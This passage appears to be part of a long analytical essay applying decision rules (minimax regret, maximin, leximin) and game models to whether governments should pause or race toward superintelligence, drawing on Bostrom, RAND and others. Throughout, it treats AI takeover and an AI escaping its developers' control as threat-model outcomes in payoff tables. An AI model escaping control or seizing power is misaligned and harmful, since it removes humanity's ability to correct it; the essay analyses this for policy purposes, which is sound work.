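In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed estimate of the lives lost to delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so roughly 62 million die during a one-year delay. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400.

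In his simplest model, people must launch superintelligence now or never, and the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x) \cdot 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97%. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The 97% figure, however, answers a question that no government faces, because governments can also wait. Bostrom's next model allows for this. If people launch after $t$ years, their expected remaining years of life are

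$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1-p_0 e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1 in 40, and $m_1$ is the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. The risk of catastrophe is $p_0$ at the start and falls at the continuous rate $r$ as safety research proceeds. The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best delay is

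$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or no delay at all if the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | None | 5% |

Waiting is worthwhile when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly quickly. If research achieves almost nothing, people die while they wait and gain almost no safety. In a fully easy world, with no risk to reduce, a one-year delay lowers the average person's life expectancy by about 34 years, because that person has a 2.5% chance of dying during the year and missing the 1,400 years of life.

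Bostrom's refinements move the best launch date in both directions. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the delay, and expecting a much better life after the launch shortens it. He counts only people alive now. In a note posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said he had left out the perspective that focuses on existential risk.

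The remaining loss is the lead over the rival. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, adds that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced pause hands their position to less careful companies. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

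This last loss accounts for most of the 80 points of regret from a mistaken pause in the example. If the rival's success only delayed growth and cures by a year, D would be close to W, and a government minimising regret would pause. The regret argument for racing therefore depends on the claim that the rival would gain lasting control and use it badly.

### The cost of racing in a hard world

If racing is a mistake, it leads to takeover, after which nobody can correct the mistake. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) compares this error with a mistaken pause. The paper tests a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety decision well enough to make it. One test case is whether heads of government should sign a treaty, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, that bans work towards superintelligence.

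| | Wrongly refusing the treaty | Wrongly signing it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Human extinction | Lost economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and the risk of falling behind countries that do not sign or comply |
| Can a country reverse it? | It could sign later | It could withdraw and resume development |

Both decisions in this list can be reversed only up to a point. One step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, as Barrett and colleagues break it down, is that the first lethal failure is final. A country can sign late only if that failure has not happened yet. A country that withdraws from the treaty does not regain a lost lead. Losing the lead is also a greater danger under Pause than under the treaty, because under Pause the leader stops alone.

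The list contains no sizes, so it helps a government rank the two errors but not calculate a regret. It does suggest that B should include both the lives a pause saves in a hard world and the ability it preserves to choose again once people know more. A government that counts only the lives understates B − T and leans too far towards racing.

Bostrom's later models also bear on the size of B. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the months after AI reaches roughly human ability, when researchers can test the real system, and to slow down after that. He therefore advises moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly. If he is right, a pause today has a lower B than an equally long pause later. If Amodei is right that today's models can already teach researchers most of what they need, B for a pause today would be higher than Bostrom's view implies.

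### Measuring both mistakes on one scale

Minimax regret compares W − D with B − T, so both must be in the same units. One mistake results in late cures, lost income and subjection to a foreign power, and the other may result in extinction. As Dominitz and Manski note, decision theory takes the preferences behind the numbers in a table as given. The rule therefore does not help a government work out how much worse takeover is than lost growth.

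Climate economists can often do the subtraction that regret requires because they have a welfare function, though they still argue about it. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to 100 possible states of the world, using a single welfare function to score every policy in every state.

Work on AI has mostly avoided the conversion. Gan finds that the policy under which customers lose 13% of five years' services reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and reports the two figures separately. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies minimax regret to rules for dividing computing power, and measures regret in percentage points of catastrophe probability. That makes the subtraction easy because only one kind of loss counts. If a government did the same in the example, with only takeover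 counting as a catastrophe, a mistaken pause would carry no regret, so the choice of unit would lead the government to always pause.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of methods for choosing policies from data, notes that regret has no obvious concrete meaning. One interpretation it offers is the largest compensation a policymaker might have to pay. A government could, at least in principle, compensate companies for a needless pause, but after human extinction there would be nobody left to compensate.

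Bostrom's figures can also fill in the example table in expected years of life, with some added assumptions because his model has no rival. Suppose that takeover kills everyone at once, so T is 0, and that winning in the easy world gives people 1,400 years. If the leader pauses in the easy world, the rival succeeds a year later than the leader would have. In the hard world, both sides hold back for five years, after which the AI is safe, so B is about 1,240 years. D depends on what the rival does with its medicine.

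| Expected years of life | Rival shares its medicine | Rival withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of rival dominance (D) | 1,366 | 40 |
| Cost of a mistaken pause (W − D) | 34 | 1,360 |
| Cost of a mistaken race (B − T) | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| Minimax regret | Pause | Race |
| Maximin | Pause | Pause |

Pausing is far better than racing if the rival shares its medicine, and racing is slightly better if the rival withholds it. The rules now disagree only when D is between 0 and 160 years, a much narrower range than in the original example. The range is narrower because five years of waiting is short compared with 1,400 years of life, so B is close to W.

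Still, years of life are a poor measure of what people fear from a rival's dominance. They reflect lost freedom only if it shortens lives, and they leave out everyone not yet born. The level of risk worth accepting depends heavily on whom a government counts. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Bostrom's figure of 97% comes from a simpler now-or-never choice, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but he also leaves out future generations, which most previous work had counted.

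In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a way to measure differences in value that have no natural unit. Applied here, their method assigns 0 to takeover and 100 to winning. The government then imagines choosing between living under rival dominance for certain and a gamble that leads to either winning or takeover. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a 20% chance of winning, D is 20. A similar question about the time bought by a pause gives B. These probabilities are hypothetical, so the government need not estimate how likely the hard world is. On this scale, minimax regret recommends pausing if D and B add up to more than 100.

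A value of D that looks harmless can imply a high tolerance for takeover risk. A government with D at 20 would rather take a 75% risk of takeover, with a 25% chance of winning, than accept rival dominance. Many people would refuse that gamble if takeover meant extinction. With B at 50, as in the example, a government should pause if it would accept rival dominance rather than flip a coin between winning and takeover, because its D is then above 50.

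Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. This suggests that many would refuse the gamble over AI as well, though someone who refuses the coin flip keeps their present life, which is better than living under a foreign tyranny. People's answers to such questions tend to shift with the wording. A careful government would get a range of values from these answers, which might include the point where the choice between pausing and racing changes.

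Precise values are unnecessary when the comparison is lopsided. In Gan's figures, the policy lowers the risk of catastrophe by 67 percentage points and gives up 13% of five years' services. A government that takes those figures as its best estimates would reject the policy only if it thought a catastrophe was less bad than losing about a fifth of five years' services, and nobody who believes the catastrophe could be extinction thinks that.

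A government can also overestimate a disaster. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing AI risk, discusses what happens if a regulator dramatically exaggerates the probability or severity of a catastrophe. It starts from an economic model that justifies slower adoption of AI when the damage from a disaster is large, which presupposes some idea of how large the damage would be. Under minimax regret, exaggeration can favour either pausing or racing, depending on which outcome is exaggerated. If a government sets takeover at −100 when its true value is 0, it pauses for any D above −50. If it sets rival dominance too low by the same amount, it may race when it should pause. Under maximin, a mistake of this kind matters only if it reverses the ranking.

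### Values without a limit

Some people regard extinction as infinitely bad, because it ends all future generations. If T is minus infinity and the other values are finite, a mistaken race has infinite regret and the government pauses, whatever the benefits of AI. If rival dominance is infinitely bad instead, the government races. If both are infinitely bad, both mistakes have infinite regret and the rule gives no recommendation. An infinite W, such as endless life for everyone, causes the same problem, because a mistaken pause then also has infinite regret. Bostrom limits himself to ordinary considerations partly for this reason. Outside them, he notes, expected lifespans might be infinite both with and without superintelligence, and subtracting one infinity from another has no definite result.

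If values are finite but have no limit, the subtraction works, but each side in the debate can change the recommendation by describing its disaster as worse. A supporter of pausing can always set T low enough for minimax regret to recommend Pause, and a supporter of racing can lower D in response. If values have a floor, neither side can keep doing this. A government that puts both disasters at the floor will race, because the disasters are then equally bad and winning the race is worth more than the time gained by a pause.

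*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a forum post, shows that the recommendation depends heavily on the payoff values even when they are all finite. Its writer avoids infinite payoffs because they lead to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a boundless reward overrides everything else. The post then uses minimax regret to argue against a pause. A country that pauses might find that a rival secretly continued and gained permanent control, while a country that cheats risks only sanctions or military strikes if caught. The second loss is much smaller, so minimax regret favors cheating.

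A commenter objected that the AI itself might win, in which case the country that cheated would lose too. The writer agreed that this would make the prize a gamble, but maintained that nobody could verify a rival's compliance.

The example table shows how much the objection matters. Suppose the worst result of racing is a penalty that leaves the country with a payoff of 40, rather than takeover with a payoff of 0. The regret from a mistaken race is then only 10, and the government pauses only if D is above 90. If the worst result is takeover at 0, it pauses if D is above 50, and if takeover is at −1,000, it pauses if D is above −950.

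## How the list of possible worlds changes the verdict

Each column of the example table combines an assumption about whether the technology is easy or hard to control with an assumption about what the rival does. The rival presses on in the easy world and holds back in the hard one. A government that doubts the assumption about the rival has to list different worlds, and what both rules recommend can then change even if nobody changes their mind about how bad takeover or rival dominance would be.

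### Three lists of worlds

The table below gives three lists, again with illustrative values.

| List | World | Race | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival stops too | Easy | 100 | 80 |
| | Hard | 0 | 50 |
| The rival never stops | Easy | 100 | 20 |
| | Hard | 0 | 0 |
| The rival's conduct is uncertain | Easy, rival presses on | 100 | 20 |
| | Hard, rival holds back | 0 | 50 |
| | Hard, rival presses on | 0 | 0 |

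Suppose the government is confident that the rival will stop too, leaving aside whether anyone could arrange such a joint pause. Pausing in the easy world then only delays the benefits, so it is worth 80. Maximin compares the worst results, 0 for Race and 50 for Pause, and recommends pausing. Minimax regret also recommends pausing, because a mistaken pause loses 20 and a mistaken race loses 50. Any value above 50 for pausing in the easy world gives the same result, including the 70 used at the start of the earlier example, in which a joint pause turned into a tyranny.

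Now suppose the government is sure that the rival will never stop. In the easy world, Race is better by 80 points. In the hard world, the rival's AI escapes control whatever the government does, so both options are worth 0. Race therefore dominates Pause, and the government needs no further rule. Maximin alone would rank the two options equally, because the worst result of each is 0. This is a good reason to look for dominated options first, as Dominitz and Manski do.

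A government uncertain about its rival has three worlds to consider. The worst result of each option is again 0, so maximin produces a tie. Dominance no longer breaks the tie, because Pause is better in the hard world where the rival holds back. The largest regret is still 50 for Race and 80 for Pause, so minimax regret recommends racing.

### A catastrophe that no option prevents

The tie comes from the hard world in which the rival continues. If every option has the same value in one world, and no other result in the table is lower, then every option has the same worst result, and maximin ranks them equally regardless of their other results. But no option has any regret in that world, so adding or removing it never changes what minimax regret recommends.

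Bostrom pointed out in his early work on existential risk that no policy can reduce the chance of human extinction to zero, if only because some event in distant space could end life on Earth without warning. Extinction is therefore a possible result of every option, so maximin requires choosing whatever would be best if extinction were imminent. Bostrom concluded that under maximin we should all live as though there were no future to protect, which he thought implausible.

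His version differs slightly from the tie in the table, because some options are a little better than others even in a doomed world. Suppose that in the hard world where the rival presses on, a pause by the leader delays the takeover by a few months, so Pause is worth 1 there. Maximin now recommends Pause. Suppose instead that the delay is worth nothing, but a leader at the frontier would notice the failure sooner and save a few people. Race is then worth 1 in both hard worlds, while Pause is still worth 0 in the one where the rival presses on, so maximin recommends Race. In both cases, a single point in the world where the choice makes the least difference decides the recommendation, even though the options differ by 80 points in one world and about 50 in another.

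The leximin tie-break offers a partial reply. In the uncertain list, the next-worst result is 0 for Race and 20 for Pause, so a government that follows leximin pauses, as it did in the original example. Leximin ranks two options the same way with or without a world in which they have equal value, so adding a catastrophe that is equally bad under every option doesn't change the ranking.

The reply fails as soon as the catastrophes differ by a point, because then there is no tie to break. Leximin's result can also depend on how finely someone divides up the worlds. In the earlier case, where rival dominance is as bad as takeover, leximin favoured Race. If the hard world is split in two, according to whether the first warning signs come early or late, and the values stay the same in both, leximin favours Pause. From worst to best, Race now has results of 0, 0 and 100, and Pause has 0, 50 and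 50, although only the description has changed. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem because each uses only the worst entry for each option.

### Why the rival's conduct is not a fixed fact

A decision table works only if the decision-maker's choice doesn't affect which column is true. The difficulty of controlling AI meets this condition, but the rival's behavior may not, because the rival can watch the leader and react.

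In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, because the American bomb led the Soviet Union to build its own. He notes that advocates of racing usually claim China would race whatever the United States did, while most critics think a large American project would start the race it was supposed to win. When he wrote, the Chinese leadership had not said clearly whether it wanted AI powerful enough to dominate the world, and he thought it was more interested in particular applications. On the other side, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's plan does not settle what the Chinese government would do if the United States paused.

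The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used nuclear disarmament to show how a dominance argument can go wrong when the choice affects which state of the world occurs. The following version of his example uses invented values.

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | 0 | 80 |
| Disarm | 10 | 100 |

A dominance argument can fail when the choice affects how likely each possible world is. Disarming saves money in peacetime, and a war against a disarmed country might kill fewer people, so disarming seems better whether or not war comes. But suppose that weapons deter attack, so that the chance of war is 10% for an armed country and 50% for a disarmed one. Arming is then worth 72 on average and disarming only 55. Someone who thinks, as McMahan did, that a disarmed country is a less tempting target would expect disarming to make war less likely, and could still favor it, though not because of dominance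 alone.

The same mistake is possible in the argument that the United States should race because it does better by racing whatever China does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) put that argument into a simple model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a steady pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives $a_1$, and the other receives a smaller amount, $a_2$. If only one accelerates, the steady country still comes first with probability $x$, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose $k$, representing the risk of a shared catastrophe.

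With illustrative values of $a_1 = 100$, $a_2 = 20$, $x = 0.25$ and $k = 10$, one country's expected results are as follows.

| | Rival keeps a steady pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Steady pace | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerate | 70 | 50 |

Accelerating is better in both columns, by 10 points and by 20. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The argument for accelerating is sound in the model because the countries choose at the same time and neither can see or influence the other's choice. But if the rival would copy whatever the leader did, the leader would get 60 by keeping to the steady pace and 50 by accelerating, so it should keep to the steady pace.

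### Worlds that describe how the rival would respond

"The rival races" is a poor state because it may depend on the leader's choice. The standard fix is to make the columns describe dispositions the rival already has, such as "the rival would race whatever we did." The table below combines three such dispositions with the two technical possibilities.

| | Rival always races | Rival matches the leader | Rival stops regardless |
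|---|---|---|---|
| Race, easy world | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pause, easy world | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Race, hard world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause, hard world | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The earlier lists are selections from this table. The left column alone is the list on which Race dominates, and the other two columns together are the list on which both rules recommend pausing. With all six worlds, Race and Pause tie at 0 under maximin, and minimax regret recommends racing because the maximum regret is 50 for Race and 80 for Pause.

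The rival in the original example responds to the danger it sees in its own laboratories and pays little attention to what the leader does.

With these numbers, it makes no difference whether the rival matches the leader or would stop regardless, because the table gives Race 100 in both cases. But a rival that matches might make racing worse, since developers under pressure might cut corners. In the easy world, Race might be worth 85 against a rival that matches and 100 against one that has stopped. The regret from mistakenly pausing against a matching rival would then be only 5 points. Minimax regret would still recommend racing as long as the rival that always races stays on the list, because only the largest regret counts.

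A leader that races could also provoke an attack. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of racing, seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) explains why this is doubtful. People usually want to race because they believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both beliefs are true, a rival that saw itself losing would have a strong reason to strike first.

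A government that fears the rival's AI enough to set D at 20 should expect the rival to fear American AI in the same way, so it cannot easily justify leaving the attack off its list.

Suppose the list also includes an easy world in which the rival would attack a leader that raced but would stop if the leader paused. Pausing is worth 80 there, and racing is worth the value left after the war. With D at 20, the regret from a mistaken pause can reach 80, so adding this world changes the recommendation of minimax regret only if the war is worse than takeover. With D at 40, the regret from a mistaken pause is at most 60, so minimax regret recommends pausing if the value left after the war is below 20. Without this world on the list, it would recommend racing.

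### Game models of the race

A government that lists the rival's possible dispositions still has to judge which are realistic. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help it work out when each kind of conduct would serve the rival's interests.

In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country gains from accelerating alone if

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right)(a_1 - a_2) > k.$$

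The left side is the value of the extra chance of coming first, and the right side is the cost of the shared risk. With the numbers above, the left side is 20, so a cost of 10 gives a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 30, a country gets 50 by accelerating alone and 60 if both keep a steady pace, so neither wants to accelerate first. The game is now a coordination game. Both countries accelerating is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 30 by accelerating and only 10 by holding back. Abraham and colleagues find that in every version of the model, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

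The cost $k$ is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once the rival has accelerated, holding back removes none of the danger and gives up part of the chance of coming first. The list on which the rival never stops has the same structure. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the results could change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

They also study a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let $h$ be the chance that it arrives in a given round, and let $r_s$ and $r_a$ be a country's interim earnings in a round from a steady pace on both sides and from accelerating alone. If both countries commit to one pace for the whole game, a steady pace on both sides is stable when

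$$\frac{h}{1-h}\left[\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right)(a_1 - a_2) - k\right] < r_s - r_a.$$

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the bracket is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the steady pace must earn only about 1.1 points more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 10 points more. Restraint is therefore easier to maintain when people expect AGI to be far off. Countries can also keep a steady pace until the other side accelerates and then accelerate for good, which is one way a rival can match the leader. This threat works only if each side can detect what the other is doing.

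*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, reaches a similar result with different payoffs. It responds to Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI safety treaties, who observed that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building an AGI and using it are the same act. A country that had paused would have nothing to retaliate with, so he thought an agreement could not hold unless the chance of doom was well above 50%.

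In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, nothing happens if neither side builds. If one side builds alone, it wins unless it loses control of its AI. Let winning be worth 1, let losing control be worth $-m$, and let $q$ be the chance of losing control. When the other side pauses, building is worth

$$(1-q) - qm,$$

which is above 0 only if $q$ is below $1/(1+m)$. If losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, as Ash assumed. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which both sides prefer to hold back as long as the other does. How bad it would be to lose the race has no effect on the threshold, because a country whose rival has paused is not at risk of losing. In the example's terms, with a joint pause worth 80, winning worth 100 and takeover worth 0, losing control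 is four times as bad as winning is good, so the threshold is 20%.

A commenter objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad, because the winner would control the resources of the future or its leaders might avoid dying of old age. That would push the threshold back towards 50%. The post also concedes that if one side builds, the other does better by building too, unless doom is certain, so the practical difficulty is assuring each side that the other has stopped.

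That concession depends on the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. The author noted in a reply that the conclusion changes if a misaligned AI on the losing side could cause one too. Suppose that any AI either side builds has the same independent chance of escaping control, and that one escape means takeover. If both sides race, both AIs must stay under control for the leader to win. If the leader pauses, only the rival's AI must stay under control to avoid takeover. With W at 100 and D at 20, pausing is better when the chance of escape is above 80%. At 90%, racing is worth 1 and pausing is worth 2. If a world like this is on the list, Race no longer dominates even when the rival never stops, though the gain from pausing is too small to change what minimax regret recommends.

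The models discussed so far take the danger as given and test whether restraint is stable. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft by AI governance researchers, models how the danger affects a rival's behaviour. Two states compete to deploy a risky technology. Their knowledge grows by chance, and in each period they may wait, deploy a weaker version they understand well, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. The more powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, it can deploy without risk. A disaster is worth −1 to both sides, victory is worth 0, and defeat is worth somewhere between 0 and −1, depending on how hostile the states are to each other. An endless stalemate is better than defeat and worse than victory. The model therefore assumes that a shared disaster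 is worse than the rival's victory.

In a numerical example with fairly low hostility and one state ahead, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster on each attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard may wait, and above 20% the leader may wait too. This gives some support to the original example's assumption that a rival holds back in a hard world, provided the rival can see how dangerous the technology is. It also means that a small safety improvement can raise the total risk, because states may then deploy a technology they would otherwise have left alone.

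Stafford and colleagues also find that if hostility is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not take the gamble unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up. A leader that pauses lets the laggard catch up, so in this model a pause could make the laggard more careful if hostility is high and less careful if hostility is moderate.

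*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes four patterns of behaviour, including one in which the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. The frontrunner fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, whereas the laggard fears it less and sees a small chance of overtaking. In the paper, a pause slows a country without taking it out of the race, so the result does not carry over directly to a leader that stops altogether. But it does describe a rival that races because the leader has paused, which is the case that opponents of a pause worry about.

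A rival might race even if it expected reaching AGI to leave it worse off. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, firms race although reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts them towards speed and raises the risk of doom. The model is of companies, and governments have other motives. But if governments behaved similarly, one could not infer from a rival's racing that the rival thought the world was easy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices, which make it costly to break a promise, can help in some circumstances.

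None of these models establishes how China would respond to an American pause. Their results depend on payoffs that nobody has measured, and most of the models assume that both sides agree about the size of the danger. They still give a government some reason to include more than one kind of rival in its list of possible worlds, because always racing and matching the leader can both be sensible, depending on how much the rival fears a catastrophe.

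### Which worlds belong on the list

The recommendation of minimax regret depends heavily on the easy world in which the rival always races. Removing that world from the list lowers the regret from a mistaken pause from 80 to 20, and the rule then recommends pausing. Maximin depends instead on the hard world in which the rival always races. The rule ties when that world is on the list, but without it the worst result of Pause is 20 and maximin recommends pausing. An argument about whether the rival would really keep racing can therefore matter more than an argument about the values in the table.

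Mild worlds matter much less. Mateusz doubts that the winner of a race would gain a decisive advantage, and thinks the result might be a standoff like the Cold War. If winning were then worth only 60 and falling behind 45, the regret from a mistaken pause would be 15 points. Adding this world to the list does not change the recommendation, because pausing still carries an 80-point regret in the world where winning is decisive. To change the recommendation, a sceptic has to persuade the government to remove that world from the list.

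In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) quote their own earlier guidance that an unrealistically small list of possible worlds makes some undominated options look dominated, while an unrealistically large one makes some dominated options look undominated.

Both errors are easy to make here. If a government wrongly assumes that the rival never stops, Race dominates and Pause drops out of consideration. The opposite error can bring back the idle pause, in which the government also stops safety research. The ordinary pause dominated it, but if the government adds a far-fetched world in which the safety research itself lets an AI escape, the idle pause does better in that world and is no longer dominated. With enough strange worlds on the list, almost no option is dominated, and the strangest world may determine what a worst-case rule recommends.

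The obvious answer is to list only credible worlds, but that standard is vague. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's defence of maximin similarly requires that the threats be realistic. Dominitz and Manski admit that their guidance was too loose to apply, because it replaced one vague word with another. Manski had earlier found that the Oxford English Dictionary defined "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible".

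### Degrees of membership

In the same November 2026 paper, Dominitz and Manski propose that a decision-maker give each world a degree of membership in the list, from 0 for an impossible world to 1 for a full member, instead of simply including or excluding it. The idea comes from fuzzy set theory, a branch of mathematics in which things can partly belong to a set.

Degrees of membership look like probabilities, but Dominitz and Manski point out that they need not add up to 1. A government can therefore change one world's degree of membership and leave the rest alone, whereas raising one world's probability means lowering another's.

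Let $\mu(s)$ be the membership of world $s$. The weighted form of minimax regret multiplies each regret by the membership of its world:

$$\min_{c \in C} \; \max_{s} \; \mu(s)\left[\max_{d \in C} w(d, s) - w(c, s)\right].$$

Suppose the government gives full membership to all six worlds in the table of dispositions except the easy world in which the rival always races, which it finds only partly credible.

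| Membership of the easy world where the rival always races | Largest weighted regret of Race | Largest weighted regret of Pause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 | Race |
| 0.7 | 50 | 56 | Race |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | Pause |
| 0.1 | 50 | 20 | Pause |

The recommendation changes at 0.625. In the last row, the largest regret from pausing is 20, which comes from the other easy worlds. The government no longer has to either list the world fully or leave it out, but it still has to explain where the 0.5 comes from. Dominitz and Manski offer no method for this and describe the choice of memberships as subjective.

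They test the weighted rules against three requirements. A rule should respect dominance. Worlds with zero membership should have no influence. And if a rule picks the option that is best in some world, raising that world's membership should not change the pick. Weighted minimax regret and a weighted version of expected value meet all three, but weighted maximin can fail the last two.

The original example, where maximin recommends Pause, shows the failure over impossible worlds. If we add a world that the government considers impossible, with membership 0, every value in that column is multiplied by 0. The lowest value for both Pause and Race is then 0, so the rule can't choose between them, much as with the shared catastrophe.

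The other failure appears if the government adds 10 to every value in the original example, so that no result is 0. Race is then worth 110 in the easy world and 10 in the hard world, and Pause is worth 30 and 60. Give the hard world full membership and the easy world a membership of 0.2. The lowest weighted value is 10 for Race and 6 for Pause, so the rule recommends racing. Now raise the membership of the easy world to 0.5. The lowest weighted value is still 10 for Race but has risen to 15 for Pause, so the rule recommends pausing. The government has come to take more seriously the very world in which racing is best, and has stopped racing as a result. (Dominitz and Manski illustrate this failure with values that are all negative, but there the reversal cannot happen. It needs positive values, as here.)

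Giving a world a low membership moves its results towards 0. When values are positive, this makes the results look worse, so a barely credible world gains influence over a rule that searches for the worst result. When values are negative, it reduces the world's influence, as it should. The weighted rule can therefore change its recommendation when someone adds the same amount to every cell, while ordinary maximin and minimax regret never do.

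Any list may also omit the world that turns out to be true. Dominitz and Manski mention work on climate policy that applied minimax regret to six prominent climate models, and note that all six could be wrong. They therefore allow the list to include a "none of the above" world. Nobody can state how well each option would do in that world, but a decision-maker may be able to set limits on how much better one option could be than another.

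Such limits can express a precautionary argument for pausing AI. Suppose the government believes that surprises outside its list would favour Pause by 0 to 100 points. The weighted regret of Race in the residual world is then up to 100 times that world's membership. The largest regret of Pause on the six listed worlds is 80, so the government pauses only if it gives the residual world a membership of at least 0.8. If it has already lowered the membership of the easy world, where the rival always races, to 0.7, then 0.56 is enough. An advocate of racing would reject the limits because a pause could also bring unpleasant surprises, such as a breakthrough by a country that nobody was watching.

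Dominitz and Manski concede that people may find it hard to attach a number to a world they cannot describe. They plan to ask decision-makers for these numbers, called degrees of membership, and to study how the decision-makers would use them.

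## How the list of available policies changes the verdict

Race and Pause are only two of the policies a government could adopt. Under minimax regret, adding a third policy can change the choice between them even if the government rejects it, because a policy's regret in each world is how far it falls short of the best policy available there.

### An option that nobody chooses

Suppose an adviser proposes Dismantle, which means destroying the country's means of building frontier AI, such as its largest data centres and most advanced chip factories. In the easy world the rival wins, as it does under Pause, and the leader also loses its chance of catching up, so Dismantle is worth 10. In the hard world it is worth 90, because a country without data centres cannot restart quickly, whereas a pause runs for a set time and may end before anyone has found a safe method. The 90 is illustrative, and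 it is generous because it assumes the rival holds back for just as long.

| | Easy world | Hard world | Worst result | Largest regret without Dismantle | Largest regret with Dismantle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| Pause | 20 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Dismantle | 10 | 90 | 10 | – | 90 |

Adding Dismantle raises the best available result in the hard world from 50 to 90, so the regret of racing there also rises from 50 to 90. Pause now has a regret of 40 in the hard world, but its largest regret is still 80, in the easy world. Dismantle's largest regret is 90, also in the easy world. A government that follows minimax regret therefore switches from racing to pausing, although it has learned nothing about AI or its rival, and although Pause no longer has the highest expected value at any probability of the hard world. Maximin recommends Pause with or without Dismantle,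 because adding a policy doesn't change the worst results of the others.

The switch happens only if the new option is worth more than 80 in the hard world. If Dismantle were worth 70 there, racing's largest regret would be 70, still below 80. A dominated option, such as the idle pause, cannot cause a switch because the option that dominates it does at least as well in every column, so adding it changes nothing.

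Whoever draws up the list can exploit this. A supporter of racing who finds Dismantle on the list could add Sprint, which means racing with no safety research. If Sprint is worth 140 in the easy world and −5 in the hard one, the largest regrets are 90 for Race, 120 for Pause, 130 for Dismantle and 95 for Sprint, so minimax regret recommends Race again.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because the availability of an undesirable option can change the choice among the others, a fault he considered very serious. A story told about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser shows how odd this behaviour looks in daily life. He orders apple pie when a waitress offers apple or blueberry, then switches to blueberry when she tells him there is also cherry.

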